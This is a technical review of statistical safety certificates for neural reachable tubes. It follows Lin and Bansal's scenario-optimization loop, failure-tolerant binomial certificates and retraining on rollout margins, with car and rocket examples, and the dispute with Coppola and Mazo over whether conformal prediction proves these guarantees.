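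The choice of round is a more serious problem. The scenario theorem applies to a round chosen in advance, but the loop stops at the first round in which no rollout fails. Given that outcome, the round's samples are no longer ordinary independent draws from $S$. If a bad set has a 5% chance of passing a test, someone who tests it on ten fresh batches and reports only a batch that passed has a 40% chance of certifying it. Lin and Bansal's loop is safer than this because it shrinks the set after every failed test. But each round still gives a bad set another chance to pass, and a proof about one round doesn't account for those chances.

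### Counting every round

An elementary argument closes the gap (it is a calculation made here, not one from Lin and Bansal). Consider round $i$. The earlier batches have already fixed its candidate set $S_i$, and the new batch is independent of them. If the violation rate of $S_i$ is some $p_i>\varepsilon$, the chance that all $N$ rollouts succeed is

$$(1-p_i)^N<(1-\varepsilon)^N.$$

The loop can accept a bad set only if this happens in one of its rounds. There are at most $M$ rounds, so adding up the chances gives

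$$\Pr\{\text{the loop accepts a set with violation rate above }\varepsilon\}\le M(1-\varepsilon)^N.$$

This is the binomial test with no failures, with an extra factor of $M$ for the repeated attempts. The argument uses no optimization theory, and it works however the loop picks its next threshold, provided that each batch is new. To keep the risk below $\beta$ it is enough that

$$N\ge\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac1\beta+\ln M\Big).$$

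The number of rollouts needed per round grows only with the logarithm of the maximum number of rounds, so allowing more rounds adds few rollouts to each. At $\varepsilon=10^{-3}$ and $\beta=10^{-16}$, solving the exact inequality gives 36,823 rollouts for a single round and 39,125 per round for a maximum of ten.

Both figures are far below 75,683, so Lin and Bansal's batches were large enough. Their one-line condition on the sample size has enough slack to cover the repeated rounds. It makes $(1-\varepsilon)^N$ at most $e^{-2}\beta^2$, which keeps the total risk below $\beta$ as long as $M$ is no more than $e^2/\beta$, or about $7/\beta$. That allows some $7\times10^{16}$ rounds for $\beta=10^{-16}$ and 147 for $\beta=0.05$. The theorem is therefore true for any feasible run, although the published proof doesn't establish it.

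Control theorists had worked out this kind of accounting about ten years earlier. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, studied algorithms that propose a candidate, test it on a fresh sample, and propose another if it fails. They divide the allowed risk among the rounds, giving round $k$ a share $\beta\mu(k)$, where the shares $\mu(1),\mu(2),\dots$ add up to at most 1. If each test is large enough for its share, the chance of ever accepting a bad candidate is at most $\beta$, even with no cap on the number of rounds. For a test that tolerates no failures, shares proportional to $1/k^2$ lead to

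$$N_k=\left\lceil\frac1\varepsilon\ln\frac{\pi^2k^2}{6\beta}\right\rceil.$$

With Lin and Bansal's parameters, this comes to 37,340 rollouts in the first round and 40,112 in the fourth. The requirement stays below 75,683 for the first 200 million rounds (an illustrative calculation). Alamo and colleagues sample from the same distribution in every round, whereas Lin and Bansal sample from a shrinking set. The argument still holds because it treats each round's candidate as fixed before that round's sample is drawn.

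The algorithm in *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (Chamanbaz, Dabbene and colleagues, 2013) also stops at the first round in which every test sample passes. Unlike the published proof, this paper states explicitly that the confidence in its theorem is a probability over the samples of all the rounds together. It adds that each round needs newly drawn samples.

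Lin and Bansal's loop meets that condition because the threshold under test depends only on earlier batches. The same batch can therefore be used to test the current threshold and, if the test fails, to set the next one. Calafiore (2016), in *On Repetitive Scenario Design*, instead uses separate samples. He solves a scenario program on one sample, tests the solution on another, and starts from scratch if it fails.

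The repaired bound limits the chance that a run ends by accepting a bad set. The chance that an accepted set is bad can be higher, because it counts only the runs that stop before the cap. The two are nearly equal if almost every run stops before the cap, but if only one in a hundred does, the second could be up to a hundred times the first.

Lin and Bansal remark that scenario optimization can also bound the error of a run that reaches the cap, but they leave the details to future work. Part of the answer follows from the single-round theorem, which applies to round $M$ because $M$ is fixed in advance. With probability at least $1-\beta$, the failing states above the newest threshold make up at most a fraction ε of the set that round $M$ sampled from. If the newest threshold cuts that set in half, the same failing states could make up as much as 2ε of what remains.

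### The car, three cars and a rocket

Lin and Bansal first tried the loop on the Dubins car network whose training they had cut short. The network had three hidden layers of 512 units, and training took less than half an hour. The loop stopped after four rounds, or about 300,000 rollouts, with a threshold of 0.3728. The margin function measures distance in metres, so at least one state for which the network predicted a clearance of 37 centimetres led into the disc. At the three headings Lin and Bansal plotted, the corrected tube covers the entire true tube.

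Lin and Bansal then drew a million new states from the certified set, and three of the rollouts failed. Those three states had learned values above 0.3728, so the ideal correction must be higher than that. The measured failure rate, $3\times10^{-6}$, is more than three hundred times lower than the certified bound of $10^{-3}$. Most of that gap comes from the tiny β. A batch of 75,683 samples with no failures would support a bound of about $4\times10^{-5}$ at 95% confidence, but they required a much higher confidence level.

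For the fully trained network, the loop returned a threshold of −0.0016. The threshold can be negative because the loop starts at $-\infty$ and considers every state, including those the network classifies as unsafe. Here the highest learned value of any sampled failure was slightly below zero, so the states with values between −0.0016 and zero joined the candidate set, making it slightly larger than the network's original safe set. The sampled rollouts were evidence that the network's values for those states were too conservative.

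A million fresh rollouts from this set gave 32 failures, about ten times as many as for the undertrained network. This doesn't make the undertrained network better, because the threshold's exact position among the last few failing states depends partly on chance, and both failure rates are within the $4\times10^{-5}$ that a batch with no failures supports.

Lin and Bansal suggest using the threshold to compare networks when no grid solution exists, for example to choose between training settings. It clearly distinguished their two car networks. But the threshold depends on the worst failure in the samples, so a network that is accurate except in one small region can score as badly as one that is inaccurate everywhere.

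In another version of the car problem, the disc is a goal to reach. The learned tube extended slightly beyond the true one, and the loop trimmed it to just inside the true one, removing 10% of the set.

The loop removed more in nine dimensions. Three Dubins cars, each with the same speed and steering limits as before, had to stay more than 0.25 metres apart. Some rollouts from the set that the network classed as safe ended in collisions. The loop eliminated nearly all of these, leaving 5 failures in a million fresh rollouts, but the certified set was 26% smaller. Lin and Bansal take this loss as a sign that the learned value is less accurate in higher dimensions. It could also come from a few unsafe states with high learned values, because a threshold high enough to exclude them also excludes many safe states. Without the true tube for comparison, the percentage alone isn't enough to tell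 which explanation is right.

The last test used a rocket with six state variables: two for position, two for velocity, and one each for heading and rate of rotation. Its controller had to bring it into a landing zone around the origin. Again, 5 of a million fresh rollouts failed. Lin and Bansal also plotted 20 sampled trajectories, all of which reached the zone. The definition of success is generous because the target set restricts only the rocket's position, so a rocket that enters the zone counts as having landed whatever its heading or speed.

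### One bad region and ten thresholds

The undertrained car network's errors near $\theta=\pi$ probably account for the high threshold of 0.3728. That threshold applied at every heading, so the tube also grew where it had been almost accurate.

Raising the threshold excludes some safe starting states. A car driving directly away from the disc is closest to it at the start, so its true value is its present margin. With a threshold of zero, it may start anywhere outside the disc's radius of 0.25 metres. With a threshold of 0.3728, it must start at least 0.62 metres from the centre, which excludes more than six times as much area. For a car pointing straight at the centre, the minimum distance grows from 0.58 to 1.03 metres (illustrative calculations). The learned value is accurate for both cars, but the threshold is higher because of errors at states with a different heading.

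Lin and Bansal address this by dividing the state space into regions and running the loop separately in each. Errors in one region then raise the threshold only in that region, so accurate regions keep a low threshold. Good regions are hard to find, especially in many dimensions, where nobody can see the failures on a plot.

To set the boundaries from data, they sampled a million starting states, ran the rollouts, and trained a second, ordinary network to predict a rollout's result from its starting state, which took about an hour. They then sorted the states into ten bins by prediction, so states with similar predicted margins share a bin even if they are far apart in the state space. The last bin holds the states with the worst predicted margins, which they expected to be those near $\theta=\pi$. Running the loop in each bin gave ten thresholds instead of one. The combined safe set was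 35% larger than with a single threshold, and at the plotted headings the corrected tube still covered the true one.

The certificate holds even if the second network is inaccurate, because that network only sorts states into bins, and the certificate comes from new rollouts within each bin. A useless predictor would mix good and bad states in every bin, so the ten thresholds would help little. If the predictor were perfect, the failing states would be in their own bins, and the loop would accept all the other bins whole, whatever values the original network had learned.

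If each bin is certified separately to have a violation rate of at most ε, the rate in the combined set is also at most ε, because it is the average of the ten bins' rates weighted by volume. The chance that an unlucky sample makes at least one of the ten certificates wrong is at most 10β, which hardly matters at $\beta=10^{-16}$. The larger burden is the number of rollouts. Each bin needs its own batches of 75,683, which makes at least 756,830 rollouts in total, on top of the million used for training. In return, the engineer gets a stronger certificate, because it limits the violation rate in every bin, while a single certificate for the combined set would allow the failures to be concentrated in one.

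Lin and Bansal tried the bins only on the undertrained car and left the choice of regions for harder problems to future work. Bins can't remove the method's sensitivity to isolated failures, because one failed rollout with a high learned value still sets the threshold for its whole bin. Alamo and colleagues had proved that if every candidate has some minimum violation rate, an algorithm whose test tolerates no failures may fail to find an acceptable candidate even when one exists.

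The loop can run into this problem even when the set already meets the requirement. Suppose, for illustration, that one rollout in 2,000 fails, half the permitted rate of one in a thousand, and that failures are equally common at all learned values. A batch of 75,683 rollouts then contains about 38 failures. Raising the threshold past the highest learned value among them leaves, on average, about a thirty-ninth of the set, in which one rollout in 2,000 still fails. After two rounds, less than a thousandth of the original set is likely to remain. In their follow-up paper, Lin and Bansal describe the loop as highly sensitive to outlier errors and replace it with a method that can certify a set in which some rollouts fail.

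## 2023 to 2024: certifying sets in which some rollouts fail

A single outlier can make the loop discard a large volume. Extra simulation makes the loss worse because a larger batch is more likely to contain a failed rollout with a high learned value, which raises the threshold and shrinks the certified set. The engineer gets a smaller ε for the smaller set, but she can't use the extra rollouts to certify a larger set at the original ε. In July 2024, at L4DC, a conference on machine learning for control, Lin and Bansal presented a replacement for the loop in which each additional failure raises ε instead of shrinking the set.

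### A fixed set and a count of failures

The first of Lin and Bansal's two theorems certifies a candidate safe set $S$ that the engineer fixes before sampling, usually by choosing a threshold on the learned value. If $k$ of the $N$ rollouts from $S$ fail, she can use any ε and β with $B_N(k,\varepsilon)\le\beta$, where $B_N$ is the binomial sum in the Clopper-Pearson bound. With probability at least $1-\beta$, it then holds that

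$$\Pr_{x\sim S}\big(V(x)\le 0\big)\le\varepsilon.$$

The theorem holds for any $N$ and $k$, so every set gets a certificate, though a weak one if many rollouts fail. The starting states may come from any distribution over $S$, and ε then refers to that distribution.

This method can certify the set on which the loop performed so badly, where one rollout in 2,000 fails at every learned value. In illustrative calculations, with 38 failures in the same batch of 75,683 rollouts, it certifies the whole set at ε = 0.0015 with β = $10^{-16}$. A batch of about 225,000 would be enough to meet the original target of one in a thousand.

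Lin and Bansal prove the theorem with scenario optimization. They give each rollout the score $-J$, so that failed rollouts have scores of zero or more, and minimize a number $g$ subject to the constraint that it is at least as large as every sampled score. Then they discard the $k$ constraints that come from failed rollouts. The largest remaining score belongs to the successful rollout that came closest to failing, so $g$ is negative. By Campi and Garatti's discarding theorem, applied with a single decision variable, the probability that a new score exceeds $g$ is at most ε. Every failed rollout has a score above $g$, so the violation rate is also at most ε, and the inequality $J\le V$ extends the bound to the truly unsafe states.

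The discarding theorem requires $k$ to be fixed in advance, but here $k$ is the number of rollouts that fail. The bound is still correct. Because the engineer fixes $S$ before sampling, the bound follows directly from the binomial test, without an optimization problem.

### The conformal version

Lin and Bansal's second theorem starts from the same rollouts and uses split conformal prediction. It states that the safe fraction of $S$ follows a Beta distribution:

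$$\Pr_{x\sim S}\big(J(x)>0\big)\sim\mathrm{Beta}(N-k,\;k+1).$$

The derivation again uses $-J$ as the score and sets the conformal error rate to $\alpha=(k+1)/(N+1)$. The conformal threshold is then the $(N-k)$th smallest score. This is the largest negative score, so it equals $g$ in the scenario proof. The Beta distribution has mean $(N-k)/(N+1)$, roughly the share of sampled rollouts that succeeded. To get a certificate from this distribution, the engineer picks the level $1-\varepsilon$ with probability $\beta$ below it, which gives the binomial sum in the first theorem again. In 2025 Coppola and Mazo objected that the conformal theorem does not bound the failure probability, partly because $\alpha$ is not allowed to depend on the data.

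In the nine-dimensional three-car problem from 2022, $k$ = 731 of $N$ = 3,684,118 rollouts from one candidate set failed, an observed rate of $1.98\times10^{-4}$. At 90% confidence, the upper bound ε on the failure rate is about $2.1\times10^{-4}$, so at least 99.979% of the set is safe. With β = $10^{-16}$, ε is about $2.65\times10^{-4}$ (an illustrative calculation). Cutting the risk of a false certificate from one in ten to one in ten quadrillion raises ε by only 27%, because 731 failures are enough to estimate the rate precisely.

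The batch size is the smallest number of rollouts that, if none fails, certifies ε = $10^{-5}$ at β = $10^{-16}$. The one-line condition that Lin and Bansal used in 2022 would have required about 7.6 million.

Because both theorems give the same ε, Lin and Bansal ask whether the two methods are equivalent in general. They treat the ranking of calibration scores as a scenario program with one variable, like the one for the ring around the drone's target. Discarding the $\lfloor(N+1)\alpha-1\rfloor$ largest scores (the brackets mean rounding down) leaves the conformal threshold as the solution, and the discarding theorem gives the same binomial sum. They conclude that the methods are equivalent "not only for verification of neural reachable tubes but also more generally". To their knowledge, their proof was the first to show a strong relationship between the two fields.

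The proof turns every split conformal threshold into a scenario program with one variable, but it doesn't turn a program with several variables, such as finding the smallest circle around a set of points, into a conformal problem, so "equivalent" is too strong. It also requires independent samples, whereas the average guarantee of conformal prediction requires only exchangeable ones. In 2025, O'Sullivan and colleagues worked in the other direction, using conformal prediction with a suitable score to recover the bound on a scenario program's average violation. They too believed that theirs was the first formal connection. For an engineer with one fixed set and a count of failures, both theories give the same certificate.

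### Volume against violation rate

The main practical gain is that an engineer can see how much volume she would lose by requiring a stricter certificate. For a network trained on the three-car problem, Lin and Bansal calculated ε for the set above each of a range of thresholds. The 2022 loop gave only one set for comparison, with a volume of 0.56 (evidently as a fraction of the state space) and certified as 99.999% safe. Accepting 99.974% instead raised the certified volume to 0.81, an increase of about 45%.

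Lin and Bansal call this a small decrease in safety. The permitted failure rate rises by only 0.025 percentage points, but that makes it 26 times as high, going from 1 in 100,000 to 26 in 100,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious a failure would be. The added states make up 0.25 of the 0.81, so under the new certificate at most about 8 in 10,000 of them would fail, even if all the failures were among them.

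Campi and Garatti had drawn a similar trade-off curve in 2011 for a curve-fitting problem. They fitted a band around 2,000 data points, then progressively discarded points that forced the band to be wide. Discarding the first ten reduced the width from 6.08 to 4.32 and raised the bound on the chance of missing a new point from 1.7% to 3.1%. Discarding the next eighty reduced the width to 2.06 and raised the bound to 9.7%. In both their example and the three-car problem, much of the conservatism that results from tolerating no violations comes from a few extreme cases.

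Lin and Bansal's theorem covers a single set. To choose a point on such a curve after seeing it, an engineer must therefore list the possible thresholds before sampling and add up their risks, as with the number of discards. With β = $10^{-16}$, a thousand thresholds have a total risk of $10^{-13}$.

Extra simulation now helps as well. For a fixed safety level of 99.968%, the largest volume that Lin and Bansal could certify grew with the number of rollouts and then levelled off. Both effects follow from the binomial sum. As an illustration, at ε = $3.2\times10^{-4}$ and β = $10^{-16}$, a batch of about 115,000 rollouts must have no failures, while a million rollouts may include 184 (1.8 in 10,000) and ten million about 2,745 (2.7 in 10,000). As the permitted failure rate approaches ε from below, sets with higher violation rates begin to pass. Once it is close to ε, further rollouts gain almost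 nothing, because a set whose true violation rate is above ε should not pass.

### Retraining on rollout margins

At that point the learned value function $\tilde V$ limits the certified volume. A threshold can only divide the state space along level sets of $\tilde V$, so if the network gives some failing states higher values than many successful ones, no threshold can exclude those failures and keep those successes. The rollout margin $J$ would be the ideal function to threshold, because the states with $J>0$ form the largest set without failures under the given controller. Lin and Bansal therefore adjust the network so that its output at the starting time is closer to $J$.

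This is ordinary supervised learning, since the simulator supplies the right answer for any state. They sample $n$ states, run the rollouts, and continue training the network on the results with the loss

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\big(\tilde V(x_i,0)-J(x_i)\big)^2.$$

The weight $w_i$ is 1 when the network is optimistic ($\tilde V$ is above $J$) and $10^{-3}$ when it is conservative, so an optimistic error counts a thousand times as much as a conservative error of the same size.

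Suppose the network must give the same value to a hundred neighbouring states, of which ninety-nine have a margin of 0.1 and one has a margin of −0.1. With equal weights, the best common value is the average, 0.098, so the failing state passes as safe. With a weight of $10^{-3}$ on the successful states, the best value is −0.082. This weight lets one failing state outweigh up to a thousand successful ones with margins of the same size. The network only needs to rank successful states above failing ones. Values that are too low everywhere by the same amount do no harm, because the engineer can lower the threshold to match.

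Training for too long could fit the sampled states at the expense of others, so Lin and Bansal save the network at intervals and use separate validation data to choose a version. They keep the one whose highest learned value among failing validation states is lowest. This is an imperfect proxy for certified volume, because lowering all of a network's values by the same amount would improve its score without certifying any more states. A poor choice of version can reduce the certified volume, but it can't make the certificate false.

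The retrained network only defines the boundary of the set, and the original network still supplies the controller. Each margin in the training data comes from running that controller, so the retrained network predicts only that controller's success. If the retrained network's gradients were used for control, the trajectories would change and the predictions would no longer apply.

The new set needs a certificate from fresh rollouts, because the training and validation rollouts helped to shape it.

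In 2022, Lin and Bansal had already trained a second network to predict rollout margins, but they used it only to sort states into ten bins, each with its own threshold. Drawing the boundary directly from the predictions avoids having to choose bins and run a batch of rollouts in each.

### Three cars and two rockets

Lin and Bansal tested the retraining on three problems, each time looking for a large set with ε at most $10^{-4}$ at β = $10^{-16}$. They used the new counting method for both the retrained and original networks, so the differences between them come from retraining alone.

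For the three cars, retraining increased the certified volume by 2.3%, from 0.782 to 0.800. On the plotted slice, the boundary moved most where the third car is between the other two, and Lin and Bansal suggest that safety is harder to model there. Tolerating failures had a much larger effect. If all the three-car figures come from the same network, relaxing ε from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ had already raised the volume from 0.56 to 0.782 without retraining.

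The gain was larger for the rocket from the 2022 experiments, which has to reach a landing zone. Its certified volume rose from 0.334 to 0.366, an increase of 9.58%. Most of the newly certified states are in the lower left of the plotted slice. Lin and Bansal found that trajectories from those states drop out of the bottom of the region on which they had trained the network. The value of a state depends on the values along the trajectory from it, and these trajectories pass through states outside the training region. Grid solvers have the same problem at the edge of the grid.

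Part of this gain may not reflect successful landings. Lin and Bansal define the landing zone as $|p_x|<20$ and $p_y<20$, which has no lower edge. If the simulator used that definition, a rocket that fell far below the intended zone would still count as having landed once it was within 20 metres horizontally of the zone's centre.

The hardest test added no-go zones. The rocket had to reach the landing zone without going below the zone's altitude or entering an obstacle to the zone's left, 100 metres high and 10 metres wide. Lin and Bansal found no threshold that met the target for the original network, so its certified volume was zero. Retraining raised it to 0.19. The altitude rule also forbids the kind of low approach that may have inflated the previous result.

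### Why the controller was better than the values

The steering was identical before and after retraining, so the original controller could already land the rocket from nearly all of that 0.19, even though the network that produced it ranked those states no better than states that fail. This is possible because certification compares the network's values for states anywhere in the state space, while the controller uses only the slope of the value at the rocket's current state.

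For the rocket, even the steepness of the slope is irrelevant. Its first control, $\tau_1$, can take any value from −250 to 250, and in the expression $\nabla\tilde V\cdot f$ it multiplies the coefficient

$$c_1=0.3\,\frac{\partial\tilde V}{\partial\omega}+\cos\theta\,\frac{\partial\tilde V}{\partial v_x}+\sin\theta\,\frac{\partial\tilde V}{\partial v_y},$$

where $\omega$ is the rate of rotation and $v_x$ and $v_y$ are the two velocities. In the simpler rocket problem, the controller wants the value to fall, so it sets $\tau_1$ to −250 when $c_1$ is positive and to 250 when it is negative. An error in the learned value changes the steering only if it changes the sign of $c_1$ or of the matching coefficient for the second control. More generally, replacing $\tilde V$ with any increasing function of itself multiplies its gradient by a positive number, so the best control stays the same.

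Lin and Bansal attribute the rocket's good controller to the relative order of the value levels in the lower left, which was still right even though the values were wrong. The order can have been right only within a region. If it had been right over the whole state space, a suitable threshold on the original network would have picked out the successful states, and retraining would have gained nothing.

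An error that differs between regions is consistent with both facts. Suppose the network's values in one corner of the state space are five metres too pessimistic. This doesn't change the slope there, so the rocket still steers correctly and lands. But a threshold that suits the other regions excludes the corner, and one loose enough to include it also includes failing states elsewhere. Training on rollout margins can correct the offset because the margins show how each rollout actually ended.

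Retraining moves the boundary but doesn't change the controller, so we can infer little from a volume of 0.19 about how much of the state space a better controller could make safe. Lin and Bansal planned to use rollout margins to make methods such as DeepReach more accurate in the first place, which could improve both the controller and the boundary.

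## 2025 to 2026: does conformal prediction prove the safety claim?

In February 2025, Coppola and Mazo, control engineers at Delft University of Technology, argued in a note in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that Lin and Bansal's conformal theorem does not give a valid safety guarantee. They consider conformal prediction unsuitable for estimating a failure probability from independent trials and recommend classical binomial intervals instead. In 2026 the machine-learning conference ICML listed the note as a poster, with the same abstract.

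The binomial test already proves the certified numbers for a candidate safe set $S$ fixed before sampling, so those numbers hold however the dispute is resolved. Whether conformal prediction also proves them remains open. The answer matters for thresholds chosen using the data, because the binomial proof does not apply to them.

### Covering a score and bounding a failure rate

Coppola and Mazo start from Vovk's theorem on split conformal prediction. Higher scores mean worse results. For an error level $\alpha$, the threshold is the $(r+1)$-th largest of a batch of $N$ scores, where $r=\lfloor\alpha(N+1)-1\rfloor$. The predicted set contains every result that scores at or below the threshold. With probability at least $1-B_N(r,\varepsilon)$ over the batch, a new result falls outside this set with probability at most $\varepsilon$.

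Coppola and Mazo raise two objections to using this theorem for a safety certificate. First, the engineer must choose $\alpha$ before she sees the scores, but Lin and Bansal set it to $(k+1)/(N+1)$, where $k$ is the number of failures they have just counted. Second, the theorem bounds how often a new result falls outside the predicted set, which changes from batch to batch. A certificate must bound the failure rate of rollouts, which doesn't depend on the batch.

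Their example uses just two rollouts. A rollout scores 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds, and it fails with an unknown probability $p$. They choose $\alpha$ between 2/3 and 1, so $r$ is 1 and the threshold is the lower of the two scores. If both rollouts fail, the threshold is 1 and the predicted set contains both possible results. If at least one succeeds, the threshold is 0 and the predicted set contains only success. The theorem's confidence is then

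$$1-B_2(1,\varepsilon)=\varepsilon^2.$$

For example, if ε = 0.9, then in at least 81% of batches a new result should fall outside the predicted set at most 90% of the time. If $p$ is 0.9 or less, every batch meets this target, because even a prediction of success is wrong at most 90% of the time. If $p$ is 0.95, a prediction of success is wrong too often, and only a prediction that allows both success and failure meets the target. The method makes that prediction when both rollouts fail, which happens in 90% of batches. The theorem therefore holds, but only because the method so often allows both results.

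Coppola and Mazo confirmed this pattern in a simulation. For each of 99 values of ε, they tested one failure rate slightly above ε and one slightly below, drawing 50,000 pairs of rollouts for each rate. The theorem held in every case. When the failure rate was above ε, only the batches in which the method predicted both results met the target.

Coppola and Mazo then consider a batch with one failure and one success. The method predicts success, and an engineer might conclude with 81% confidence that $p$ is at most 0.9. If $p$ is actually 0.95, she is wrong, and so is everyone else whose batch leads to the same conclusion. They infer that the theorem gives no information about the probability of failure.

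### The papers they criticize

The note names three papers. It criticizes Lin and Bansal's paper and a 2024 paper by Chilakamarri, Feng and Bansal on reachability for black-box systems, which relies on Lin and Bansal's framework. The third, *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023), has the strongest defence.

Vincent and colleagues simulate a robot repeatedly under a fixed controller and calculate upper bounds on its costs and its probability of failure. They use the Clopper-Pearson bound for the probability of failure and prove it directly from the binomial distribution. Coppola and Mazo's objections do not affect that proof because it does not use conformal prediction.

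Vincent and colleagues also tested the bound on a simulated four-legged robot. They ran 10,000 rollouts to measure the true failure rate, then calculated the bound 1,000 times from fresh batches of 100 rollouts, with β = 0.2. Some of the bounds fell below the true rate, but no more than the 20% that β allows.

Coppola and Mazo dispute a remark that Vincent and colleagues make after the proof. Vincent and colleagues say that the bound also follows from their theorem on quantiles, which they had adapted from conformal prediction. They conclude that conformal prediction applied to results of 0 and 1 reduces to the Clopper-Pearson bound. Coppola and Mazo reply that their two-rollout example disproves this.

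### From a predicted set to a failure rate

A method with 81% confidence may be wrong for 19% of batches, so the one wrong conclusion in the example does not refute it. The method should be judged by how often the engineer draws a wrong conclusion.

Suppose she follows a simple rule. If the predicted set contains only success, she claims that $p$ is at most 0.9. If it contains both results, she claims nothing, or equivalently that $p$ is at most 1. When $p$ is 0.95, her claim is false whenever at least one rollout succeeds, which happens in 9.75% of batches. This is well within the permitted 19%. For any $p$ above ε, the share of batches with a false claim is $1-p^2$, which is less than $1-\varepsilon^2$. The rule therefore gives a valid confidence bound. (The argument in this part is a calculation made here, not one from either paper.)

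The same rule works for any number of rollouts and for scores that can take values other than 0 and 1. If the predicted set contains no failures, every failure lies outside it, so $p$ is at most the probability of falling outside the set. If that probability is at most ε, so is $p$. If the predicted set contains any failures, the engineer makes no claim.

Vincent and colleagues already give a test of this kind. To check whether a robot meets its safety constraint with a required probability, an engineer can calculate an upper bound on the corresponding quantile of the constraint function and accept the controller if the bound is zero or less. They prove that this test accepts an unsafe controller with probability at most β and note that counting failures gives an equivalent test.

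For two rollouts at 81% confidence, the rule with a fixed level compares with the Clopper-Pearson bound as follows.

| Failures in two rollouts | Predicted set | Claim from the fixed level | Clopper-Pearson bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | success only | $p\le0.90$ | $p\le0.56$ |
| 1 | success only | $p\le0.90$ | $p\le0.90$ |
| 2 | success and failure | $p\le1$ | $p\le1$ |

The Clopper-Pearson bound also depends on trivial answers. When $p$ is 0.95, the bound holds only if both rollouts fail, and then it equals 1. Coppola and Mazo's complaint that the method reaches its confidence level by predicting everything would therefore apply equally to the interval they recommend.

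The two methods differ only when no rollout fails. The Clopper-Pearson bound then falls to 0.56, while conformal prediction at the fixed level still gives 0.90. To get 0.56 from conformal prediction, the engineer would have to use $r=0$ after a batch with no failures and $r=1$ after a batch with one, which means choosing the level after seeing the data, as Lin and Bansal did.

### Choosing the level after counting the failures

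Choosing $r$ this late does not weaken the guarantee on the failure rate. For a fixed $\beta$ and each $r$ from 0 to $N-1$, let $\varepsilon_r$ solve $B_N(r,\varepsilon_r)=\beta$. The limit $\varepsilon_r$ rises with $r$. The engineer counts $k$ failures, sets $r=k$ and claims that $p\le\varepsilon_k$. If all the rollouts fail, she makes no claim.

Her claim is false when $\varepsilon_k<p$. If no $r$ satisfies $\varepsilon_r<p$, the claim is never false. Otherwise, let $r^*$ be the largest such $r$, so that the claim is false exactly when $k\le r^*$. The engineer doesn't know $r^*$, but it is fixed because it depends on the true failure rate and not on the batch. If she had used level $r^*$ from the start, a batch with $k\le r^*$ would have given her a predicted set containing no failures. A new result would then fall outside that set with probability at least $p$, which is more than $\varepsilon_{r^*}$.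 Vovk's theorem, applied at the fixed level $r^*$, limits the probability of such a batch to β.

Vincent and colleagues' remark is therefore correct, although it leaves out these steps. Coppola and Mazo are right that Vovk's theorem alone does not justify Lin and Bansal's choice of $\alpha$. The missing step also completes the ordinary proof of the Clopper-Pearson bound. For an engineer with a fixed set, conformal prediction therefore adds nothing, and Coppola and Mazo's advice to use the binomial interval is sound.

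Making other choices after seeing the data can weaken a guarantee. If an engineer tests $m$ controllers on separate rollouts and keeps the one with the lowest bound, Vincent and colleagues guarantee that bound only with confidence $(1-\beta)^m$, which is about 60% for ten controllers and β = 0.05. Each controller's bound can be false independently of the others, whereas false claims about a single failure rate all occur when $k\le r^*$, so their probabilities do not add.

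O'Sullivan and colleagues separately made the timing objection to the scenario theorem, in which Lin and Bansal set the number of discards to the observed $k$. Lin and Bansal's two proofs therefore have the same gap.

The gap makes an intermediate step of both proofs false. That step bounds the probability that a new rollout does worse than the narrowest success in the batch, either by failing or by succeeding with a smaller margin. An illustrative calculation again uses two rollouts at 81% confidence, with a true failure rate of one half and continuously distributed margins. The bound on doing worse is 0.56 after no failures and 0.90 after one. It is false in 29% of batches, more than the 19% allowed at that confidence level. The claim about failures alone is never false in this example, because the true failure rate is below both bounds.

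So the certificate still holds, but the stronger statement from which Lin and Bansal derived it does not. An engineer can use their ε to bound the failure rate, but not to bound how often a new rollout will have a smaller margin than every successful rollout in her batch.

### A constant with a Beta distribution

Under Lin and Bansal's conformal theorem, the safe fraction of $S$ instead has the distribution $\mathrm{Beta}(N-k,k+1)$. This cannot be literally true, because once the engineer has fixed the set, the controller and the certification distribution, the safe fraction is a single number, $1-p$. The number of failures, $k$, varies between batches. In the three-car problem, another batch from the same set could easily have given 704 or 758 failures instead of 731, which would have produced a different Beta distribution for the same safe fraction.

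The Beta law in Vovk's theory describes how the probability that a new score falls within a threshold varies with the random batch used to calculate that threshold. The law holds for a fixed $r$. Lin and Bansal replaced $r$ with the observed $k$ and applied the law to a quantity that doesn't depend on the batch.

The statement holds under a Bayesian reading, which treats the unknown safe fraction $s$ as random and updates a prior belief about it. After $N-k$ successes and $k$ failures, a prior density proportional to $1/s$ leads to exactly $\mathrm{Beta}(N-k,k+1)$. This prior is unusual because its total weight is infinite and concentrated near $s=0$, where nearly every rollout fails. But the more common uniform prior gives $\mathrm{Beta}(N-k+1,k+1)$, which is practically the same distribution for millions of rollouts. (This comparison is the report's own calculation.) An engineer can therefore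 read the curve that Lin and Bansal plotted for the three cars as a description of her uncertainty, as long as she accepts a prior, which conformal prediction does not supply.

Lin and Bansal also derive an average guarantee that a rollout is safe with probability at least $(N-k)/(N+1)$. This formula is not a reliable lower limit when computed from the observed $k$. As an illustration, suppose that 2% of rollouts fail and an engineer runs 100. The formula gives a safe fraction of at least 99.0% if none fail and 98.02% if one fails. Both values are above the true 98%, and one of these two cases occurs in 40% of batches. The formula's average over many batches is below the true fraction, but the engineer has only one batch.

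### Proofs that connect the two theories

O'Sullivan and colleagues connect conformal prediction and scenario optimization more carefully than Lin and Bansal did, with proofs in both directions.

To get from conformal prediction to scenario optimization, they add the new scenario to the old ones, solve the optimization problem again, and score each scenario by the value of its constraint at the new solution. The scenarios that determine the solution have scores of zero, and the rest have negative scores. They then set $\alpha=d/(N+1)$, where $d$ is the number of decision variables, and prove that the predicted set consists of exactly those new scenarios that the old solution satisfies.

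The proof assumes a fully supported problem, in which exactly $d$ scenarios determine the solution, and it has two cases. If the old solution satisfies the new scenario, adding it does not change the solution, so the $d$ scenarios that determined the solution still score at least as high as the new one, which is enough for the predicted set to include it. If the old solution violates the new scenario, the new scenario becomes one of the $d$ that determine the solution. At most $d-1$ others then score as high, so the predicted set excludes it. The average conformal guarantee then becomes the classical scenario result that the average violation probability is at most $d/(N+1)$.

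In the other direction, they treat the ranking of scores as a scenario program with one variable and $r$ discards, much as Lin and Bansal did. Unlike Lin and Bansal, they fix $r$ beforehand, so the scenario theorems give both the average guarantee of conformal prediction and its guarantee for a given share of batches.

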